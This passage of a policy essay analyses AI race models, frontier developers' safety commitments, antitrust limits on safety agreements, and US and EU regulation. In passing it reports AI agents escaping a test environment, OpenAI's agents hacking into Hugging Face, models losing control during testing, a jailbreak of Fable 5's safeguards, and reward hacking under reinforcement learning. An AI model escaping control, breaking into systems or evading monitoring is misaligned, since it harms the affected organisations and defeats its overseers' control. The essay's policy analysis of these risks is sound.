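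*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which the first team to build a powerful AI wins everything. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and some maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI is safe, so a winner with s = 0.6 has a 40 percent chance of causing a disaster.

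A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity". At e = 1, the team thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the runner-up can overtake only by going just below s − Δ. Overtaking is then worth about s − Δ to the runner-up, and letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The runner-up stays behind if:

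s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ

which simplifies to:

s ≤ Δ ÷ e

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of s = Δ ÷ e, or full safety if its lead is large enough. With a lead (Δ) of 0.3 and enmity (e) of 0.5, the safety level is 0.6. If the lead shrinks to 0.15, the safety level falls to 0.3, and the chance of disaster rises from 40 to 70 percent.

Extra teams make the race more dangerous mainly because they shrink the lead. With n teams, the average gap between the best two is μ ÷ (n + 1). Information about capabilities also adds to the danger. Teams that know nobody's capability, not even their own, all choose safety s = μ ÷ (n × e). A team that knows only its own capability c chooses s = c ÷ ((n − 1) × e + 1). The table applies these formulas to a race with μ = 4 and e = 1, with safety capped at 1.

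| What teams know | Chance of disaster, 2 teams | Chance of disaster, 5 teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own | 8% | 33% |
| Everyone's | 23% | 45% |

Information increases the danger partly because a team in a close race cuts safety sharply, while a team with a comfortable lead can't offset this by going above full safety. Lower enmity reduces the danger a lot. If e falls to 0.5, the figures in the bottom row drop to 12 and 27 percent. When enmity is low and teams know only their own capability, an extra team can even reduce the danger slightly, because the winner is then likely to be more skilled and can take more precautions and still win.

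The model has one race with one winner, and no customers who might punish a careless developer, so it fits a race to recursive self-improvement better than competition for office software. Its idea of enmity is still useful for judging real companies. If Anthropic's employees believe that no rival would act as responsibly, as Coxon reported, they have a reason to accept more risk to win.

### When helping the safer developer backfires

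In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) present a later model, in which developers pay for safety and performance out of the same budget. They assume that safety spending lowers the chance of a disaster and that performance spending improves a developer's position against its rivals. They calculate numerically how developers would divide their money, then test the effect of subsidising one of them.

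Subsidising a developer usually made disaster less likely if the developer was much more safety-conscious than its rivals, but often made it more likely if the developer was only somewhat more safety-conscious. A plausible reason is that the subsidised developer spends part of the money on performance, and its rivals then take money from safety to keep up.

These results depend on the numbers the researchers chose, so they don't show how much safer than its rivals a real company has to be. But the same logic applies to customers and investors who give their money to a slightly safer company. If the difference in safety is small, the extra competition their money creates might cancel it out.

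### What Anthropic promises

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the current version since July, sets out what the company will do in three situations involving competitors.

| Situation | What Anthropic says it will do | Must it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, while it believes it has a significant lead |
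| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction | Yes, until it does |
| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

The first two cases apply only to "highly capable" models, which is a very high bar. Models meet it if they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. They also meet it if AI progress reaches double the fastest pace the company has seen without significant help from AI, and AI is plausibly the main cause of the speedup.

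Neither of these cases covers a close rival with weak safeguards. If even one such rival exists, Anthropic has no clear lead and its competitors don't all have strong safeguards, so neither promise to delay applies. The promises also don't apply when information is missing, because each requires clear or strong evidence. Karnofsky concedes that it is very hard to know how well competitors protect their models, or what their unreleased ones can do.

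Anthropic does promise some things regardless of its rivals. It will keep protections against chemical and biological weapons at least as strong as its present ones, including classifiers at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in cases the policy doesn't cover. Of the safeguards discussed earlier, it has unconditionally promised to keep the classifiers, which now add about 1 percent to computing. Protecting the weights from foreign states is far more expensive, and Anthropic has left that as a recommendation for the whole industry.

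The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, included a commitment, since dropped, to pause training or delay release whenever its models got ahead of its safeguards. It had a narrow exception for an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the second version widened this exception, letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous level of ability without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

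In February 2026, the third version removed the pause commitment altogether. Williams and Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, describe this as a change in Anthropic's starting point. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards, which it could weaken if rivals didn't match them. It now starts from weaker safeguards, which it will strengthen if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

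### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind promise

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in the version of April 2025, still starts from required safeguards and explains when OpenAI may relax them. This can happen if another frontier developer builds or releases a model with "High" or "Critical" capability in an area the framework covers, such as biological weapons, without comparable safeguards. OpenAI then has to:

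- confirm rigorously that this has happened;
- judge that relaxing its own safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- acknowledge the change publicly;
- keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

The last condition does little to restrain OpenAI if the rival has no safeguards, because almost any safeguard would be more protective. Most of the restraint has to come from the second condition, and OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met.

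Google DeepMind makes a vaguer reservation. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework says that some measures protect society only if all relevant organisations adopt them, and that Google's adoption may depend on whether others do. The framework doesn't list conditions like OpenAI's, so outsiders would find it hard to tell whether Google had used the reservation properly.

OpenAI's clause applies only if a rival acts first. Anthropic's policy is more permissive on this point because the company can now be the first to build a dangerous model with safeguards weaker than it recommends, provided it doesn't have a clear lead. However, the policy also requires Anthropic to publish more about its reasoning.

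### Was Anthropic right to drop the pause?

Karnofsky, who led the revision, argues that the old commitments had begun to do harm. Anthropic's leaders thought its models might well reach the next level of ability within two years. The old policy would then have required security against state-backed theft, and Karnofsky saw no way to achieve that in time without a pause that could last years. Staff therefore had a reason to argue that the models hadn't reached that level, which distorted their assessment of the risk.

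Karnofsky also doubts that a pause would achieve what its supporters hope. In the politics of 2026, a company that stopped alone would look "deluded and over-alarmist" while its rivals found it easier to hire and raise money. Nobody can specify years in advance when stopping will be wise. Anthropic strengthened its safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer show convincingly that its models added little to the risk of biological weapons. Nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high.

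In Karnofsky's experience, ambitious targets can work if they are achievable. Anthropic built its classifiers largely because its old policy put pressure on it to resist jailbreaks. But this example also supports the case for binding commitments, since many people at the company understood that policy as binding.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to view it more favourably. They had never expected Anthropic to pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. They also welcome its new Risk Reports, which assess the overall danger from its models, including some used only internally. But they think Anthropic is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies may copy the weaker promises but not the reports. They add that if the problem is one of collective action, Anthropic should be pushing harder for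 regulation.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's change to its policy has made later promises harder to believe, including promises between companies. He credits Anthropic with admitting the change before it had to break its promise. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says that Anthropic employees described the old policy as binding more than a dozen times. People relied partly on those assurances when choosing jobs and deciding whether to support the company. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who considers the new policy an improvement, agrees that staff had made the old commitments sound much firmer than they turned out to be.

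Mowshowitz also predicted that Anthropic would use its rivals as a "basically universal excuse" for going ahead, and promised to admit his mistake if Anthropic paused for an extended period at real cost. In November 2026, Anthropic came closer to such a pause than many critics expected. It delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, so it could improve its safeguards. It also paused the general release of new frontier models, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The company said no safety incident had prompted the delay, which let it move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 issues in its internal systems.

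Six weeks is a substantial delay when the best open-weight model is only 93 days behind. But Anthropic had the best public model at the time, so we still don't know what it would do if a less careful rival were ahead. OpenAI has also accepted a delay. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from an isolated test environment. Both cases count against the simplest race models, in which a developer never gives up time that a rival could use.

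### How marginal risk can excuse everyone

The policies of OpenAI and Anthropic both let a developer argue that its marginal risk is small. Every developer can correctly make this argument at the same time.

Suppose five companies sell equally capable models, and none of them blocks help with biological weapons. An attacker needs only one. Say the chance of an attack is 10 percent a year while any of the models is unprotected, and 1 percent if all five have safeguards. Each company works out what its own safeguard would change:

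risk without it: 10%

risk with it, while four rivals remain unprotected: 10%

marginal risk: 10% − 10% = 0

Each of the five companies correctly finds that its marginal risk is zero, but together they make the risk 9 points higher than it needs to be.

The excuse is much weaker when a model could cause a catastrophe without a human attacker. Suppose each of the five companies runs a powerful model internally, and each model has an independent 2 percent chance of escaping control and causing a disaster. The total risk is:

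1 − 0.98^5 = 9.6%

If one company stops, it falls to:

1 − 0.98^4 = 7.8%

That company's marginal risk is 1.8 points, nearly the full 2 percent. A rival's carelessness hardly reduces it, because a second uncontrolled model adds to the danger from the first. A developer that cites its rivals therefore has to say which kind of risk it means.

It also has to show that the rival's model is a substitute. Anthropic did this when it restored Fable 5 by testing whether weaker models could find the same software vulnerabilities. A benchmark score close to Fable's would not have been enough, because models with similar average scores can differ widely in one dangerous skill.

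Comparing each new model with the ones already on sale also lets small increases in risk add up. If every release adds half a point of risk and every developer considers that negligible, ten releases add 5 points that no one decided to accept. Using a fixed baseline avoids this. For new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, for example, Anthropic's policy suggests comparing a model's help with what a team could do using only the best models of 2023.

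If Anthropic believes that the industry's total risk is high and goes ahead partly because its own contribution is small, the policy also requires it to publish how it compares with its competitors and what it has done to encourage regulation. If that reason plays a major role in the decision, the report must be approved by the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge significant total risk even when its own share is small, so readers would at least see the total risk even if each company reported adding none.

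However, the company still makes the assessment itself. As Williams and Freund point out, a clause that lets a developer continue when its marginal risk is small gives the developer a reason to conclude that the risk is small.

### An agreement on limits

Rivals can escape the prisoner's dilemma by agreeing on a standard, and OpenAI has proposed one. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 30, 2026), chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers could pass each limit only after showing that they had adequate safeguards, and the limits would loosen as safety methods improved. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models do.

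OpenAI argues that cautious developers will fall behind unless everyone follows the same rules. But, as Constantin notes, its proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

**What to measure.** OpenAI suggests perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text before it gets any post-training. The model gives each possible next token a probability. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and:

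perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. If that probability rises to one in three, the perplexity falls to 3, so lower perplexity is better.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published the company's figures a few days earlier. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him admitting that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands. In the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, such openness makes a race more dangerous. But an agreement still requires it, because companies can't enforce a limit without being able to see what they are limiting.

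On December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published Anthropic's figures too and offered to work on shared measures. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) warns that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, which comes after pre-training. The table shows how much this matters for OpenAI's older models, using figures from Kaplan's article as reported in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. The ability scores come from Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index.

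| Model | Loss before post-training | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher.

A limit on loss would still slow progress somewhat. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, found that the ability of open-weight models with the same perplexity rose 52 percent as fast as that of the best open-weight models overall, with an uncertainty range of 35 to 75 percent. If the same were true of the leading closed models, six months' worth of progress under a fixed limit would take:

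6 ÷ 0.52 = 11.5 months

The range is 8 to 17 months. Ivanov warns that the result may not apply to closed models, especially if developers respond to the limit by spending more on post-training.

That response could also make models less safe. Kaplan expects a limit on pre-training to push developers towards reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to maximize its score instead of doing what people want. Kaplan would combine measures including tests of finished models, direct tests of whether they can evade monitoring, and outside auditors who work inside the companies. Developers would also wait before using a new model to build its successor.

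Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period on its own, while Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days for the industry. The gap gives a rough idea of how much more delay Anthropic thinks is worthwhile if its rivals accept it too, though the company says it may lengthen its own period over time.

**Whether companies would keep the agreement.** In the payoff table, a company that breaks an agreement to test gains $2 billion on that model. If its rival notices and stops testing as well, both lose $4 billion on every later one. Let d be how much each generation of models matters to the company compared with the one before it. Keeping the agreement pays if:

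4d ÷ (1 − d) ≥ 2

This is true when d is at least 1/3. If the violation stays hidden for two generations, d has to be at least 0.58. Companies therefore have a stronger reason to comply when outsiders can inspect their unreleased models, where violations would be easiest to hide. But if a company thinks its next model could win the race for good, later generations hardly matter to it, so the threat of retaliation does little to deter it.

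### Whether competition law allows it

An agreement between rivals to hold back their best products resembles a cartel. In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a good motive doesn't make a restraint lawful. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to shoddy and dangerous work, but the court held that a restraint can't be defended by arguing that competition itself is unreasonable.

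Companies have also used technical agreements to avoid spending on public protection. In 1969, the US Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and the carmakers settled. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal requirement. Regulators therefore have reason to be suspicious when competitors meet to decide how good a product should be, even if the competitors are AI companies trying to increase safety.

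The legal risk depends on what the companies agree to. Sharing methods for detecting jailbreaks, or writing a safety standard that anyone can adopt, leaves them free to compete and is fairly easy to defend. An agreement to limit what models can do or to delay a launch is much riskier because it restricts what customers can buy. European law can exempt an agreement that benefits consumers, goes no further than necessary and leaves real competition in place. A safety agreement might qualify, but the companies would have to prove that it meets these conditions.

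In Pachocki's version of the proposal, as Kaplan describes it, each company adopts the common limits individually. This may be legally safer, because a company can decide on its own to stop at a published limit, and American law generally allows rivals to behave alike if they haven't agreed to. But the more the companies negotiate over where to set the limit, the more their conduct looks like an agreement.

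Companies that want to agree on a safety limit can first ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge their plan under antitrust law, although its answer wouldn't stop customers or competitors from suing. The Defense Production Act offers more protection. It lets the US government approve voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, and gives companies that follow them a defence against antitrust claims. A law that set the same limit for every developer would avoid most of the antitrust problem, because companies wouldn't need an agreement with each other.

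## Holding every developer to a comparable standard by law

Before lawmakers can hold every developer to the same limit, they have to decide what makes two standards comparable. Two companies can follow the same testing procedures and still release models where one is far more dangerous than the other. They can also reach the same level of risk by different methods.

### What a regulator has to decide

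Suppose a government wants to stop people from using AI models to make biological weapons. It could require every developer to follow the same procedure, testing each model for dangerous knowledge before release. Inspectors can easily check that the tests were run, but a developer could find a serious problem and sell the model anyway.

The government could instead require a particular safeguard, such as a classifier on every model. This is also easy to check, but it makes developers pay for the safeguard even on models that don't need it, and it can lock in a method that soon becomes outdated. A 2025 law that required Anthropic's first classifiers would have fixed the tax at about 24 percent of computing costs, a year before a 1 percent version existed.

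The third option is to compare the risk that remains once the safeguards are working. This is the fairest to developers, because each can choose the cheapest method that works, and a weak model may need no safeguards. But the regulator can't measure this risk directly, because it includes attacks that haven't happened yet. It would have to use a substitute, such as how many hours skilled testers need to break the safeguards.

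Someone then has to test the models. The developer knows its own model best but gains the most from a good result. The regulator also needs a penalty for failure that is larger than what the developer would earn by releasing the model anyway. Finally, it has to decide which developers to exempt, usually by setting a threshold for computing power or revenue.

### When a rule leaves one supplier out

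Take five companies with equally good models. Company A has an alignment tax of 10 percent, and B, C, D and E each have a tax of 2 percent. A new law requires every company except E to meet A's standard, which raises the tax for B, C and D to 10 percent.

| Comparison | Relative tax before the law | Relative tax after the law |
|---|---|---|
| A against B, C or D | 8 points | 0 |
| A against E | 8 points | 8 points |
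| B, C or D against E | 0 | 8 points |

The logit model from the discussion of prices can turn these taxes into market shares. With an elasticity of −2 when the five companies have equal shares, customers' underlying sensitivity is 2 ÷ 0.8 = 2.5. A's share before the law is:

e^(−2.5 × 0.10) ÷ (e^(−2.5 × 0.10) + 4 × e^(−2.5 × 0.02)) = 17.0%

The other four have 20.8 percent each. After the law, A, B, C and D have 19.2 percent each and E has 23.4 percent. If customers were more sensitive, with an elasticity of −5, E would have 29 percent.

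Company A gains from the law even though the law doesn't cover E, because B, C and D lose customers to both A and E. If the law required more than A already does, A's alignment tax relative to E would rise too.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 mostly sets standards for developers' procedures. It applies to developers that use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model, including later fine-tuning. The heavier duties apply only to those that also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, according to the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025).

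These large developers must publish a "frontier AI framework" that explains how they identify models that could cause a catastrophe, what safeguards they apply, how they use outside assessors and how they protect model weights. A catastrophe here means a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a weapon of mass destruction, a model that escapes control, or a model that commits a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight.

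SB 53 requires large developers to follow their frameworks as well as disclose them, but each company decides how strict its own framework is. A company that promises two months of testing and does one can be fined, while a rival that promises two weeks and does two weeks has complied. The law therefore gives developers a reason to promise less. It would also let a company weaken an existing promise, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pause commitment, as long as the company published the new version and a justification within 30 days.

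The law lets a developer disregard the risk from information that is publicly available from other sources, such as a textbook, but another AI model of this kind, such as a rival's chatbot, doesn't count as a source.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is small for companies of this size. Anthropic took in that much every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Smaller frontier developers have to publish a basic report on each model, but the penalty clause covers only large developers.

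New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and now closely follows California's law, with the same thresholds. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, New York cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

New York and California differ in two ways that could matter for comparability. Developers have to report serious incidents to New York within 72 hours and to California within 15 days. New York's financial regulator will also have a new office with the power to write further rules (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). California gave its agency no such general power. The New York office could make companies' frameworks more alike over time.

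**The case against OpenAI.** On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over the July attack in which the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. The state accuses OpenAI of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance. It seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation, the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and court orders to stop it, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). No court has ruled on the claims yet.

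The attack may not have been a reportable incident under SB 53. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, and the clause on deceptive models excludes tests designed to elicit the deception. This is a large gap, since OpenAI told the state it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reported OpenAI's reply that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major developer has found. Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their systems hacked into places they shouldn't have. A lawsuit can punish one company for the harm it caused, but it doesn't set a standard for the others.

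### The European rules

The European Union's AI Act goes further and requires developers of the most capable models to reduce serious risks. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must evaluate the model, try to break its safeguards, limit the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

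A voluntary Code of Practice describes one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed it, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The Code's safety chapter, available as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, combines all three kinds of comparison:

- Developers have to assess each model fully before they put it on the market, which is a procedure.
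- They have to encrypt unreleased weights and keep a register of every copy, which are particular safeguards.
- They have to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and add safeguards if it isn't.

The third requirement is the closest to a duty to be safe, but each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. The Code partly makes up for this by often calling for companies to use at least the "state of the art". If one developer finds a much better safeguard, the others will have a harder time justifying a worse one. That would help a company that aims to make safeguards cheap and get rivals to adopt them.

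Outside evaluators who don't depend financially on the developer also have to test the model. If a developer searches early and can't find anyone qualified, it can go ahead without them, but it has to allow for the extra uncertainty.

A developer can skip the outside evaluation if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that has already been assessed. The new model must not create any materially different way for the harm to happen. It must score no more than negligibly higher than the reference model on tests of general ability and of the dangerous ability in question. The developer must also know of no other difference that would materially increase the risk.

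For example, a company that has fully assessed its best model could release a smaller and weaker version without repeating the whole assessment. Using a competitor's model as the reference would be much harder, because the company has to know enough about that model's design, abilities and safeguards. The reference model must also have passed a full assessment or have been on the market before the Code came out in July 2025. A developer therefore can't justify a dangerous model only by showing that a rival sells one. If the reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

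This rule also makes it harder for risk to build up through many small increases. The reference model must have completed the full process, so a developer can't easily compare each release with the slightly riskier one before it. But the Code lets developers disregard minor gains in ability that don't materially increase the risk, and they make that judgement themselves.

The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a company with $65 billion in annual sales, the maximum fine would be almost $2 billion, nearly 2,000 times California's maximum for one violation.

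The Commission sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Some asked developers about safety, security and outside evaluation. Others went to more than 30 companies and asked about copyright and training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. These requests are a preliminary step and don't mean that a company has broken the law. If the answers are inadequate, the Commission can test a model itself. In September, a spokesman said the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases", according to Cornelißen (2026) in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

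| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Revenue threshold for the heaviest duties | None | $500 million | $500 million |
| Main duty | Assess and reduce serious risks | Publish a framework and follow it | Publish a framework and follow it |
| Outside testing | Usually, for developers that follow the Code | Developers describe how they use it | Developers describe how they use it |
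| Maximum penalty | 3% of turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Status | Enforceable since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | In force from January 2027 |

American law requires developers to publish more than European rules do. Large developers in California must publish summaries of their risk assessments, while developers that follow the European Code send full reports to the regulator and publish summaries only where this helps assess or reduce the risk. Publication lets customers and researchers compare companies, but a company can publish an accurate account of poor safeguards and still comply.

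### Fable 5 and GPT-5.6: standards set one model at a time

In June 2026, the US government intervened in two releases without a published standard that every model had to meet. On June 12, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended the models for everyone.

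The government cited national security after Amazon's researchers got around Fable's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had reportedly also raised concerns with officials about what all frontier models could do, not just Anthropic's, according to Hellard in *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*.

Anthropic argued that the added risk was small, because weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and the bypass had unlocked only routine defensive work. If so, taking Fable off the market did little to stop attackers, who could still use GPT-5.5 or Kimi K2.7.

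That is a good argument about the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, but it doesn't fully answer the government's concern. Fable had the abilities of Mythos behind its safeguards, and the weaker models didn't. When officials learned that one safeguard had failed, they couldn't yet know whether the same method would unlock something worse. Anthropic, Amazon and the government took about two weeks to review the evidence. A short restriction during that review was easier to justify than a long one afterwards.

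The order also shows a problem with withdrawing a model over any bypass. Blocking more harmless requests, as Anthropic did with Fable's safety margin, creates more ways to get around the safeguards without doing harm, whereas a model that blocks nothing can't be jailbroken at all.

Anthropic has since proposed scoring each jailbreak on four criteria: how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are helping to develop the scale. The scale would at least let a regulator treat a harmless jailbreak differently from a dangerous one.

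On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only about 20 government-approved organisations, as *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports. The government had asked for the staged release because of cybersecurity concerns, and general release followed in July. OpenAI agreed to the delay but said this kind of government access process shouldn't become the long-term default.

The government was somewhat consistent, in that it delayed general access to models with similar abilities. On ExploitBench, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.5 percent and Claude Mythos Preview scored 74.2 percent. But OpenAI received its request before launch and could plan around it, while Anthropic had to withdraw a product that customers were already using.

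Deciding case by case lets officials react quickly without having to predict every danger. But developers can't tell how much safety work will be enough, and a government could favour companies it likes. Favouritism was a real concern for Anthropic, which was already fighting the Pentagon in court. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, later wrote that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on future releases and to report malicious activity, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. Anthropic and OpenAI both asked for a repeatable process, and Anthropic wanted binding rules "applied equally across frontier model developers."

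### Bills in Congress

The main bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would create such a process. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations and require independent audits, continuing safety assessments and incident reports. The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk", including one that a company uses only internally, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

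Other bills rely more on penalties or a pause in development. One by Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*). Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to pause advanced AI development until a federal safety agency exists.

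The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow down or shut down a system. Defying an emergency order could cost the company $20 million a day. But the bill covers only systems that companies offer to others, and it excludes incidents during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the Hugging Face attack involved an unreleased model and began during a test. The bill might therefore not have covered it.

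**One federal rule or many state rules.** As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new risk disclosure, audit and incident reporting duties on AI developers. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, argues that companies need a consistent standard in all 50 states, and that conflicting rules are especially expensive for small businesses. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, answers that states acted because Congress didn't. He calls three years "a lifetime in AI" and objects to a proposal to block state rules for that long (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

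On November 19, Trahan outlined a compromise in which federal law would set a minimum and stricter state laws would still apply, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Training a separate model for each state is hard, so a developer that sells nationwide might follow the strictest state's rules everywhere instead of meeting 50 different standards. A federal maximum would guarantee one standard, but only Congress could strengthen it if it proved too weak.

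Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections, but President Trump can still veto their bills. Some members of both parties support rules for frontier models, so a law is possible, though its timing and strictness are uncertain.

### The bill that Anthropic circulated

In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. It would require all frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, test their models, submit to independent evaluation and maintain a security programme. But the draft would make it hard to stop one of them from releasing a dangerous model.

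Only the Commerce Department could suspend a model, and it would need a federal court order to do so. The risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and involve more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. The Amazon report on Fable 5 would almost certainly not have met that standard.

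Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, compares the draft unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act:

| | FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a model | The Commerce Secretary | A federal court, if Commerce asks |
| Outside evaluators | Need a licence | Certify themselves |
| Can the government write further safety rules? | Yes | Almost none |
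| State rules on disclosure, audits and incidents | Blocks new ones | Overrides them |

The court would have to consider how blocking a model would harm its developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, points out that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available. He thinks the bill would probably make models harder to block, because it would also stop states from blocking them.

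The draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security and on AI systems that do AI research, and it gives auditors continuing work and better access to information. Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law and AI, called it "pretty reasonable", though weaker than the FRONTIER Act in important ways. He also sees a case for limiting emergency powers if you don't trust the government to use them responsibly, as Mowshowitz reports in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic fears rules aimed at Anthropic more than a government that can't enforce rules on everyone.

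After the Pentagon dispute and the suspension of Fable 5, Anthropic had good reason to want a judge involved. But a court order doesn't have to come before a suspension. A law could let the government suspend a model for two weeks, then require the government to convince a judge to extend the suspension. This would allow fast action and still limit abuse.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, answered that the draft didn't include everything the company wanted. He promised to revise the wording on state laws so states would keep a role in setting standards for evaluators, according to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. In June, the company had said states should keep full authority unless there was a strong federal law.

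### Licensed private regulators

Governments have trouble hiring people who can judge frontier models. The experts who led the drafting of the European Code's safety chapter said the Commission's AI safety unit should grow to 100 staff, and that it needed to hire faster and recruit better to compete for them.

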